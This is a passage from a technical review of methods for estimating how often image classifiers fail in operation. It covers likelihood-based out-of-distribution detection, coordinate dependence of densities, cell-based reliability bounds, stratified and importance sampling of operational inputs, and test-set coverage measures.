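Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more fundamental objection. The density at a point depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If $y = g(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates, then in one dimension

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}.$$

The probability of every event stays the same, but the density falls where $g$ stretches the scale and rises where $g$ compresses it.

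Suppose a pixel's light intensity $L$ is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. An engineer could record $L$, its square, or its square root, which is close to what ordinary image files store.

| Recorded value | Density at a dark pixel ($L = 0.04$) | Density at a bright pixel ($L = 0.81$) |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\sqrt{L}$ | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| $L^2$ | 12.5 | 0.62 |

A low-density alarm would flag neither pixel on the first scale, only the dark pixel on the second, and only the bright pixel on the third. The probability that the intensity lies between 0.03 and 0.05 is still 2% on all three scales.

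The effect adds up over the pixels of an image. Switching from $L$ to $x = \sqrt{L}$ multiplies the density by $2x$ for every value. Compared with an image whose stored values are around 0.2, one with values around 0.8 therefore gains a factor of four per value, or 2 bits per dimension, which is almost twice the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. Whether a night image has a lower density than a day image could depend on whether the model uses raw sensor readings or processed files. Montazeran and Köthe give the choice between the RGB and HSV colour systems as another example.

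Rescaling pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 doesn't change how images rank by likelihood. Rounding to 256 levels still leaves the ranking dependent on the encoding, because the file format determines which intensities share a level.

An engineer can remove all differences in density by changing coordinates. Replacing each value of a continuous variable with its percentile gives a uniform distribution. For an image, the same method works one pixel at a time, using the percentile of each pixel's value given the pixels before it. In these coordinates, every image that the distribution can produce has a density of 1, so densities from a perfect model could not distinguish common images from rare ones.

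The entropy identity still holds in the new coordinates. The divergence between two distributions stays the same, but their entropies change. In the uniform coordinates, $H(p)$ is zero and $H(q)$ is $-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so data from any $q$ within the support of $p$ score the same as data from $p$. This removes the reversal, but it also means that likelihood can't detect unfamiliar images. A typicality test based on density can't detect them either, because every point would be equally typical.

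Pixel values are only one of several natural coordinate systems for camera images, and the distribution gives no reason to prefer them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish anomalies, which may simply lie in low-density regions of the training distribution, from inputs drawn from a different distribution. Le Lan and Dinh's argument shows that "low density" does not define an anomaly until someone has chosen the coordinates and justified the choice. The probability of a region does not depend on the coordinates, and neither does the ratio of two densities at the same point, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

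## Corrections to likelihood and what they can deliver

The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, which makes it an attractive way to correct a likelihood that ranks unfamiliar images too high. Researchers proposed such a ratio in 2019, and several other corrections appeared around the same time. Each turns the likelihood into a score for detecting unfamiliar images, but works only if those images differ from the training images in a particular way.

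### Corrections from 2019 and 2020

In the formulas below, $p_\theta$ is a density model trained on familiar images, and a higher score $S$ means an image is more likely to be unfamiliar.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second "background" model $p_b$ on copies of the training images in which they have randomly altered some of the pixels. The alterations corrupt the objects but leave much of the background statistics intact. The score is

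$$S(x) = \log p_b(x) - \log p_\theta(x).$$

If both models give an image a high likelihood just because it is smooth, the subtraction cancels that advantage. This works if unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones mainly in the content that the alterations corrupt.

Serrà and colleagues replace the second network with the image's compressed size in bits, $L(x)$:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x).$$

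The first term is the number of bits the image would take if compressed with the model. For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this averages about 10,600 bits for a test photograph and 7,300 for an image of a house number. If PNG needed 17,000 and 12,000 bits, the scores would be −6,400 and −4,700, and the house number would correctly rank as more unfamiliar. A program that compresses an image to $L$ bits in effect gives it a probability of about $2^{-L}$, so this score is also a likelihood ratio. The score works if the model saves more bits relative to PNG on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

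The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues measures how far a likelihood is from the average for familiar images, in either direction:

$$S(x) = \left|\log p_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p_\theta]\right|.$$

For a group of images, the group's average log-likelihood replaces $\log p_\theta(x)$. The test works if unfamiliar images have unusually high or low likelihoods.

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, designed a score for variational autoencoders. After training, they keep the image-generating network fixed and retrain the encoder on the single image they want to test. The score is the resulting increase in the lower bound $\mathcal{L}$ on the log-likelihood:

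$$S(x) = \max_{\phi}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi^*),$$

where $\phi^*$ stands for the encoder's original weights. This works if the original encoder is nearly optimal for familiar images and much less so for unfamiliar ones. It also requires a separate optimisation for every image.

Kim and Yoon recently tested three of these corrections on ResFlow, a normalizing flow. The table gives the AUROC for each.

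| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Complexity | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6% | 85.1% | 79.4% | 88.7% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6% | 44.6% | 80.0% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 36.3% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 18.3% | 57.4% | 60.8% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 88.0% | 97.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.9% | 8.7% | 34.1% | 96.9% |

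All three corrections improve detection of house numbers, but each one worsens detection on at least one other pair. In the last row, the unfamiliar clothing images are more complex than the digits and already have low likelihoods, so subtracting complexity cancels the difference that correctly flagged them. Kim and Yoon ran these methods as baselines for their own and altered pixels with the same probability of 0.2 for every background model. Tuning might improve the results, but it requires examples of the unfamiliar data.

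### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to each image before calculating its likelihood. It encodes every training image with a network trained on ImageNet and stores the codes in a memory bank. For a new image, $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between its code and any code in the bank. The method then adds Gaussian noise to the pixel values with a standard deviation of $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.02 when $\lambda$ is 0.95 and 0.12 when $\lambda$ is 0.7. Noise raises entropy and lowers likelihood, so the method works if the codes of unfamiliar images are far from those in the bank.

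The AUROC was at least 92% on all ten pairs of collections tested, but the likelihood of the image contributed almost nothing. The similarity $\lambda$ alone did as well or better on nine of the ten pairs. A version that discarded the image and scored only the noise reached 99.4% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 99.2% for the full method.

Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat similarity alone on these pairs, but likelihood seems to help in one of their experiments. They replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that had an AUROC of about 76%, and their method raised this to 78–82% for a flow trained on SVHN. But plain likelihood already scored over 99% on the same pairs, so adding the noise had destroyed most of the useful information.

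Montazeran and Köthe use gradients instead of likelihoods. For each layer $l$ of a Glow model, they calculate

$$s_l(x) = \log\left\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\log p_\theta(x)\right\|^2,$$

which measures how strongly the image would change that layer's weights in one step of training. They fit a normal distribution to each layer's values on held-out familiar images, then add up the negative log densities of a new image's values. This works if unfamiliar images produce gradients of an unusual size. Changing coordinates adds a term to the log density that does not depend on the weights, so for a given model the gradients stay the same.

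They also found that stopping the training early often improves detection, though not always. The table shows the AUROC for single images.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Stopped early | After 250 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 54.1% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 89.5% | 99.9% |

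The early stopping points were 10 passes through the data for SVHN, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet. An engineer who does not know what the unfamiliar data will look like has no obvious way to choose this number.

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) calculate the likelihood on codes from a pretrained encoder instead of on pixels. They fit a diffusion model to the codes of ImageNet photographs, which takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and score a new image by the log density of its code. The next table gives the average AUROC over four collections of unfamiliar images. The last column gives the result for a simpler score, the distance to the nearest training codes.

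| Encoder | Likelihood of codes | Distance to nearest codes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| DINOv2 | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50d | 83.2% | 89.7% |
| MAE | 63.8% | 66.6% |

The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. Ding and colleagues also tried to detect tumours in tissue images after fitting the model only to tumour-free tissue. The AUROC was 89.4% with an encoder trained on pathology images and 61.3% with one trained on ordinary photographs. The method works only if the encoder preserves the differences to be detected.

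### When a worse density model detects better

Li and colleagues mainly criticise detectors based on classifiers, but they also object to generative models. The probability that an image $x$ comes from an unfamiliar distribution depends on the odds

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})},$$

where ID means in-distribution. A density model estimates only $p(x\mid\text{ID})$, which by itself does not determine the odds.

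They illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar data ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly fitted model centred at −2 gives 92.1%, practically the best possible, because it ranks nearly all points by how far to the right they are. This works only because the unfamiliar data are to the right of the familiar data. If the unfamiliar data were centred at −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would be 14.5%, while the true density would still reach 85.5%.

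Li and colleagues found a similar effect in features from a ResNet-50 network. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the features of ImageNet photographs. They then degraded the model by gradually replacing its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which discards information about how the features vary together. The likelihood of familiar images fell, but detection of photographs from other classes improved at every step. In a test of flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, the worst-fitting flows detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but improving the fit beyond a certain point made detection worse.

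They raise a similar objection to typicality, which depends on the choice of statistic. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the centre is atypical if one measures distance from the centre, but typical if one averages the coordinates. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at a typical distance of 55.4, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

Detector builders' best reply is that every detector must assume something about unfamiliar data, because nobody has a representative sample in advance. Ranking by low likelihood is optimal if the unfamiliar data are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates, since $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$ is then constant. A background model or a compression program replaces the unrealistic assumption of an even spread with a more plausible one.

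There is also evidence that better density models can be better detectors. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 codes with randomly chosen settings, and the models that fitted familiar images better also detected unfamiliar ones better. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025) report in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* that modelling images at several scales improves both density estimation and OOD detection.

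Neither study refutes the degraded-mixture result, which also used features from a pretrained network. The relationship between fit and detection seems to depend on the features and the unfamiliar data, so an excellent score in bits per dimension is not evidence that a model will detect unfamiliar data well.

Both sides agree that a suitable representation is valuable. Li and colleagues describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog seems less familiar than any cat. Modelling species instead of breeds removes the problem, but it requires deciding beforehand that breeds don't matter.

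### Why a detection score cannot weight failures

A detector with a perfect AUROC may still be useless for calculating a failure rate, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the calculated failure rate depends on the size of the weights. For example, squaring every likelihood ratio leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a weight that was six times as large as another becomes 36 times as large.

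The first operator's detector shows the effect of using a likelihood ratio as a weight. The operational shares and miss rates below are the same as before, and the background shares are invented.

| Condition | Miss rate | Operational share | Background share | Ratio | Ratio scaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 75% |
| Dry night | 1% | 9% | 36% | 0.25 | 12.5% |
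| Night rain | 5% | 1% | 4% | 0.25 | 12.5% |

Weighting the miss rates by the last column gives 0.83%, but the true rate is 0.23%. Dry nights are nine times as common as night rain, yet both have the same ratio because the background model makes each of them four times too common. The ratio is only how common a condition is relative to the background distribution, so it doesn't give the condition's actual frequency.

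The weights $p/q$ that correct a test set are also ratios, but $q$ is the distribution of the test images. The ratios in the table would be correct weights for a test set with the background's mix of 60%, 36% and 4%, and would give 0.23%. Ren and colleagues' background model learns the distribution of photographs with randomly altered pixels, and nobody tests a pedestrian detector on that distribution. Their numerator also comes from training images, whose mix may differ from the mix in operation.

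The other corrections do not give frequencies either. A typicality score is the same for a likelihood that is too high and one that is too low by the same amount. Kim and Yoon's method adds a different amount of noise to each image, so its scores are not values of a single density. The likelihood of a code does come from a single density, but over codes rather than images. An engineer could fit one density to the codes of operational images and another to those of test images, then use their ratio as a weight. This weight would be correct only if images with the same code fail equally often in both sets and both densities are accurate enough.

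### Flagging, generating tests and comparing datasets

Density models and their corrections can still help engineers choose inputs for people to review. The main difficulty is false alarms. With the ViT encoder and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, Ding and colleagues' detector flags about 77% of unfamiliar ones. If 1,000 of a fleet's million images are unfamiliar, it flags about 770 of them and 50,000 familiar ones, so only 1.5% of the flagged images are unfamiliar.

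To validate such a detector, engineers should run it on operational data and have people review random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged images. The unflagged sample shows what the detector misses. Engineers should also test the detector on kinds of unfamiliar input they did not use to design it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unseen" class. It put bottles and cans in the unseen class, but did not do the same for hamsters and mice. Similarly, a detector that flags foggy images may miss images taken through a dirty lens.

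Engineers can also use a generative model to propose new test images. Someone has to check that each image shows a possible scene and has the right label, and engineers should try to reproduce important failures with a real camera. If a pedestrian detector fails on 200 of 10,000 generated images, that 2% can be treated as the operational failure rate only if the generated images have the same mix of conditions as operation and the detector fails as often on comparable real images.

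Comparing datasets is easier than judging single images because random differences partly average out. For Montazeran and Köthe's fully trained CIFAR-10 model, scoring images in groups of five raised the AUROC for CelebA from 41.4% to 91.4%. To validate a comparison between two sites, an engineer can repeatedly split one site's trips into random halves and compare their scores. The difference between the sites should be clearly larger than the differences between these halves. The engineer should also save one site's images again at another compression setting. If the scores change a lot, the apparent difference between sites could come from the file format. Datasets with different content can also have similar scores. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have nearly equal likelihoods.

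## Combining the estimated distribution with test results

To calculate a failure rate, engineers have to combine the estimated input distribution with test results. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a way to do this for classifiers, and Dong and colleagues extended it. The method divides the input space into thousands of small cells and adds up their failure rates, weighted by each cell's probability, as the earlier example did for day, dry night and night rain.

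### A two-dimensional example

Siemens Mobility set a challenge in which a network has to classify points in a unit square, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest two collected points with different labels are 0.004013 apart (the larger of their horizontal and vertical distances). Cells with sides of 0.004 are just too small to contain both, and the square has 250 × 250 of them, or 62,500.
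2. Estimate each cell's probability. Fit a kernel density estimate (KDE) to the collected points and multiply the density at the cell's centre by its area, 0.000016. A density of 2 gives a probability of 0.000032.
3. Estimate each cell's misclassification rate. Draw random points evenly from the cell, run the network on them, and count the answers that differ from the correct label. If the cell contains collected points, they supply the label. If it is empty, the network's most common answer counts as correct. If it contains points with different labels, the method sets the rate to 1.
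4. Multiply each cell's probability by its rate and add up the products. The variances of the cell estimates give a variance $V$ for the total, and the 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus $1.96\sqrt{V}$.

Dong and colleagues report results for this example and two other artificial datasets. The last column gives the bound recalculated from their figures, for reasons explained below.

| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted average over cells | Weighted estimate | Stated bound | Recalculated bound |
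|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

In the Siemens example, the weights raise the estimate because the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where points are also most common.

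### Why the bound is too low

The test error in the Siemens example is nearly four times the stated bound of 0.0049. If the test points come from the same distribution as operational inputs, the test error estimates the same failure rate without any cells or densities. With 18 errors among 1,000 test points, for example, the exact 95% interval would be 0.011 to 0.028, well above the bound. Dong and colleagues describe their estimate as a middle point and take the low average over cells as a sign that the network is robust, but robustness cannot explain why an upper bound on the failure rate is lower than the rate found by testing.

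The most likely cause is the labelling of empty cells. Suppose the true boundary between red and green is a vertical line at 0.50, and the network has learned to put it at 0.52. The network then misclassifies every point in the strip between the two lines, which covers five columns of cells, or 2% of the square. If those cells are empty, their labels come from a vote of the network's own predictions, which are all wrong there, so the method records no failures. Random test points would reveal the 2% error rate. Dong and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which rules out this kind of error.

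Cells that contain data have a different bias, because the collected points in this example are the training set, on which the network's error is only 0.0005. The only cells with reliable labels are therefore those around points the network has already learned.

The bound also doesn't match its formula. The results list a variance of 0.000004, which gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of 0.0088. The stated bound of 0.004899 follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The other two datasets show the same discrepancy, so either the column has the wrong heading or the bounds are wrong. Even the recalculated bound for the Siemens example is less than half the test error.

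Step 4 understates the uncertainty because it treats the 62,500 cell estimates as independent. The KDE has a bandwidth of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so neighbouring cells' densities depend on mostly the same points and their errors are positively correlated. Correlation can multiply the standard deviation of the sum of the estimates by at most the square root of 62,500, or 250. If 0.000004 is the standard deviation, that would raise the bound only to 0.0069. Most of the gap must therefore come from wrong labels or some other bias, which a better variance formula would not correct.

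A reviewer can also check whether the cell probabilities add up to one. If the collected points covered the square evenly, a Gaussian KDE with a bandwidth of 0.2 would put 29% of the probability outside it. The reviewer should also check the cell size, because the smallest distance between points with different labels can only shrink as data accumulate. In the dense dataset, that distance was 0.002, which required 250,000 cells. No cell size is small enough if the two classes touch.

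### The version for images

Images have far too many cells to test them all. Splitting the range of each pixel in half would already give an MNIST digit, with its 784 pixels, about $10^{236}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore test only regions around known images:

1. Train a variational autoencoder to compress each image into a short code, with 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.
2. Fit a KDE to the codes, and use the density at each code as that image's weight $w_i$.
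3. Decode each code into a clean image and define a "ball" around it, containing every image whose pixels all differ from the clean one by no more than a fixed amount. This radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.
4. Pick $k$ balls at random and estimate the misclassification rate in each. Because failures can be very rare, the method calculates small probabilities as products of larger ones, such as six successive chances of one in ten for one in a million.
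5. Calculate the weighted average $\sum w_i\lambda_i / \sum w_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the misclassification rate in ball $i$.

Zhao and colleagues' earlier version instead divided the space of codes into cells and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. The table compares the two versions. "Adversarial" training uses images with small changes designed to make the network err.

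| Network | Test error | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.0365 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | – | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.085 | 0.234 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.163 | – | 0.097 |

The two versions' estimates differ by a factor of 77 for normally trained MNIST networks with the same training and test errors. The later estimate is about a fiftieth of the test error. This may be partly because it covers 70,000 balls, the size of the whole MNIST collection, and 60,000 of those images were used for training. But even the plain error rate over all 70,000 images is about 0.0077, 16 times the estimate.

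The CIFAR-10 results could lead an engineer to choose the wrong network. Adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated failure rate by more than two thirds. The two measures move in opposite directions because the estimate relies on images drawn at random from the balls, so it mostly measures resistance to heavy noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.3 differs from the centre by an average of 0.15 per pixel, or 38 of 255 brightness levels, and each pixel changes independently. Shadows and reflections change neighbouring pixels together, which random draws almost never do.

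The same problem affects the smallest estimated failure rates. For one MNIST ball, the method gives a misclassification rate of $6 \times 10^{-19}$, which holds only if the inputs are evenly spread over the ball. If one image in a billion had a reflection that caused a failure, the true rate would be over a billion times higher.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and a real ground vehicle had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. The calculation includes each object once, in the frame where it first becomes large enough to recognise, which avoids counting strongly dependent video frames as separate inputs.

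Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate, although its mean average precision on test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For the ground vehicle, precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss can make a network less reliable overall. Neither study compares the estimated failure rate with how often the robot misclassified objects on later missions.

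They also plan to enter these estimates into a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how component failures combine into accidents. In the underwater example, misclassifying an object can make the vehicle pass too close to it. An estimate that is 50 times too low would make that branch look 50 times safer than it is.

### The assumptions

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and are frank about the weaknesses of most of them.

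| Assumption | Their own comment |
|---|---|
| Correct labels stay the same within some distance, which the data can reveal | Hard to estimate, so repeat the division into cells as labelled data accumulate |
| The dataset represents operation | May be false, because developers often balance training data |
| All inputs in a small enough cell share a label | Gives the label only if the cell contains labelled data |
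| The network beats random guessing in every cell | A strong assumption if the network fails badly in some regions, where people may have to label inputs |
| Inputs are evenly spread within a cell | Plausible for noise, less so for natural variation such as lighting |
| The cell estimates are independent | Hard to justify, and adopted largely to keep the mathematics manageable |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from which balls are tested | Reasonable if the other estimates are reliable and only a small share of the balls is tested |

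The last condition does not hold for the MNIST estimate, which uses as many balls as there are images. The variance formula for images also divides by the number of balls, no matter how uneven their weights are. If 1% of 70,000 balls had nearly all the weight, the effective sample size would be about 700, and the standard deviation would be about ten times as large as the formula gives.

### Counting the density twice

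The list also omits the problem of double counting. Images drawn from operation already appear as often as their conditions occur, so weighting each image by its estimated density counts that frequency a second time. For example, if half the drives are in rain, about half the images are already taken in rain. (This argument and example are an independent check and do not come from either paper.)

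Suppose two regions have equal volume, but one contains 90% of operational inputs and the other contains 10%. Suppose also that the network fails on none of the inputs in the first region and 10% of those in the second.

| Method | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Operational images, equal weights | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Operational images, weighted by density | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9² + 0.1²) | 0.0012 |

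Weighting by density makes the estimate about eight times too low. In general, the weighted estimate converges to $\int p^2\lambda\,dx / \int p^2\,dx$ instead of $\int p\,\lambda\,dx$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate near $x$. It is usually too low because networks tend to fail on unusual inputs. If the common region had the 10% failure rate and the rare region had none, the estimate would be slightly too high, at 0.099 instead of 0.09.

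In the image version, the density may enter the calculation twice, depending on how the balls are selected. Dong and colleagues write that they choose them "randomly" from those around the collected images but don't give the selection probabilities. If every ball is equally likely to be chosen and the images represent operational use, as they assume, the density enters twice.

The image version has balls only where there are images, so common regions contain more balls, and each of those balls also has a larger weight. The two-dimensional example gave each cell its own probability, but it included the empty cells, so it does not justify weighting the balls in the same way.

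The MNIST results fit this explanation. With equal weights, the estimated failure rate for the normally trained network was higher than its test error of 0.0235. The density weights reduced the estimate by a factor of at least 50, to 0.00047. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to a very uneven operational profile, but double weighting is also most harmful when the density is uneven. Double weighting matters much less for CIFAR-10, where the density is flatter.

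Dong and colleagues present the equally weighted average as the result for a flat profile. But if the images come from operation and the balls represent the variation around each image, the average is the operational estimate. Zhao and colleagues mention averaging over a test set as a "naive" version of their method, which would need the test set to match operation. The density-based version makes the same assumption about the data used to fit the density.

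### Labelling a sample of operational inputs

Counting the errors in a random sample of operational images doesn't require a density estimate, but someone has to label every image. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that may need a biopsy to find out whether a scan shows a malignant tumour.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. The engineer divides the unlabelled images into groups, or strata, and samples each separately. To estimate the overall failure rate, the engineer multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of all the images, which is found by counting, and adds the results. For the first operator, whose miss rate is 0.23%, the engineer could divide 10,000 labels as follows.

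| Division of labels | Day | Dry night | Night rain | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to operation | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.048 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.052 |
| Best for the overall rate | 7,190 | 2,260 | 550 | 0.040 |

Proportional division is safe but barely improves on a simple random sample here. The best division needs about a third fewer labels than a simple random sample for the same precision, but finding it requires rough miss rates from a pilot study. Equal division gives the least precise overall miss rate, though it gives by far the most precise miss rate for night rain.

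Li and colleagues formed strata from the network's confidence in its answers. They gave 20% of the labels to the 80% of images with the highest confidence, and 40% to each of the two remaining tenths. With well-trained networks for MNIST, the variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of a simple random sample, so they needed only that fraction of the labels for the same precision. But when they swapped some training labels so that the networks confused certain digits, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times that of a simple random sample.

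The division of labels explains this result. If confidence is unrelated to failure, all three strata have the same failure rate, and the variance relative to a simple random sample is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} = 3.25.$$

Confidence strata therefore work worst when a network is confidently wrong, which is one of the situations that operational testing is supposed to detect.

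Li and colleagues' own method uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer instead. It starts with 30 random images, then repeatedly adds the group of five that best matches the distribution of these outputs across the whole operational set. It uses the plain error rate on the selected images as its estimate. In 20 experiments, including steering from camera images with altered lighting or blocked areas, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. For the most accurate MNIST network (98.7%), it needed only about 30% fewer.

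These experiments mostly used 35 to 180 labels. With 180 labels, the estimates for ImageNet photographs still had a standard deviation of just over two percentage points. That precision is useful for networks with accuracies of 63% to 76%, but far too low for a detector with a miss rate of 0.23%.

### Searching for failures without biasing the estimate

A random sample from an accurate network contains few failures, so developers learn little from it. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, address this with DeepEST, which selects images likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate for this selection. It draws the first image at random. For each later image, it has an 80% chance of favouring images with low-confidence predictions or a large distance from the training data, and a 20% chance of drawing at random again.

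The correction works because the software knows each image's chance of selection. In the simplest case, with $n$ draws from $N$ images, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the image's probability of selection on each draw. DeepEST uses a version that allows for probabilities that change as the sample grows.

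Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images look suspicious, and an engineer takes half of 1,000 draws from them and half from the rest. If 20% of the suspicious images and 0.2% of the others cause failures, the engineer expects 100 failures from the first group and one from the second. Each failure has a weight of 0.02 in the first group and 1.98 in the second, so the estimate is (100 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98)/1,000, or 0.398%, which equals the true rate. A simple random sample would be about equally precise but would contain only about four failures. Guerriero and colleagues similarly report estimates about as precise as those of existing methods, with 5 to 30 times as many failures.

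In the example, half of the estimate comes from a single unsuspicious failure, which is the weakness of this approach. An image with no chance of selection is a worse problem, because no correction can account for it. If the selection probability is proportional to one minus the confidence, an image with a confidence of exactly 1 can never enter the sample. Drawing some images at random, as DeepEST does, prevents this.

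*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compares eight sampling methods, five of them new, and reports that the new ones do better in almost all settings. One score that guides selection is based on a kernel density estimate of the network's internal activations and is high for unusual inputs. If this density is inaccurate, the sample contains fewer failures or the estimate becomes less precise, but the estimate stays unbiased because the correction uses the known selection probabilities, not the density.

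### When a density is needed

Labelling a random sample of operational inputs is preferable when an engineer can draw one and label enough of it. The sample includes combinations of conditions that nobody thought to list, in proportion to how often they occur.

Reweighting test images to match the mix seen in operation requires operational frequencies. So does any estimate made before launch, when there are no operational images yet. In both cases, probabilities for broad conditions are much easier to check than a density over pixels or codes.

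The cell method is most attractive when the target failure rate is very low. Showing that a rate is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 labelled inputs, even if none fails. The cell method appears to need far fewer because it extends each label to a whole region, but this works only if the labels and the distribution of inputs within each region are right. Those conditions may be realistic for a system with two or three sensor readings, if people label a random selection of the empty cells. For camera images, testing the balls is more useful as a separate check on how the network handles noise.

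An approximate density can also help engineers decide where to look for failures. Zhao and colleagues propose starting from inputs that are both common in operation and likely to cause errors, generating natural-looking variations of them, and retraining the network on any failures. A poor density would waste some of this effort but would not distort a failure rate estimated from a separate random sample. Engineers have to draw and label that sample after retraining, because a network will do unusually well on images it has just learned to classify.

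## Measuring how well a test set covers the distribution

Engineers often have to use a test set assembled from old recordings, track tests and simulations instead of a random sample of operational data. They then need to know whether the test set contains every relevant condition (completeness) and whether the conditions occur in the same proportions as in operation (representativeness).

The simplest measure of completeness is the share of required conditions with at least one image. For representativeness, an engineer can compare each condition's share of operation, $P(c)$, with its share of the test set, $Q(c)$:

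$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|.$$

This is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have no condition in common. Here are two possible test sets for the first operator's detector.

| | Operation | Balanced set | Dry set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 33.3% | 91% |
| Dry night | 9% | 33.3% | 9% |
| Night rain | 1% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Conditions present | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
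| Distance $D$ from operation | | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The balanced set covers the whole operational distribution but in the wrong proportions. Its unweighted miss rate is 2.03%, compared with a true rate of 0.23%, and weighting can correct the difference. The dry set has nearly the right proportions and an unweighted miss rate of 0.18%, but weighting cannot correct its error because the set leaves out part of the distribution.

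### Combinations of conditions

Conditions can also matter in combination, but a test set rarely has room for every combination. Testers of conventional software often cover only every combination of values for any $t$ attributes. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) defines total $t$-way coverage as the proportion of these combinations that appear in at least one test. The following four images cover every pair.

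| Image | Light | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Motorway |
| 2 | Day | Rain | City |
| 3 | Night | Dry | City |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Motorway |

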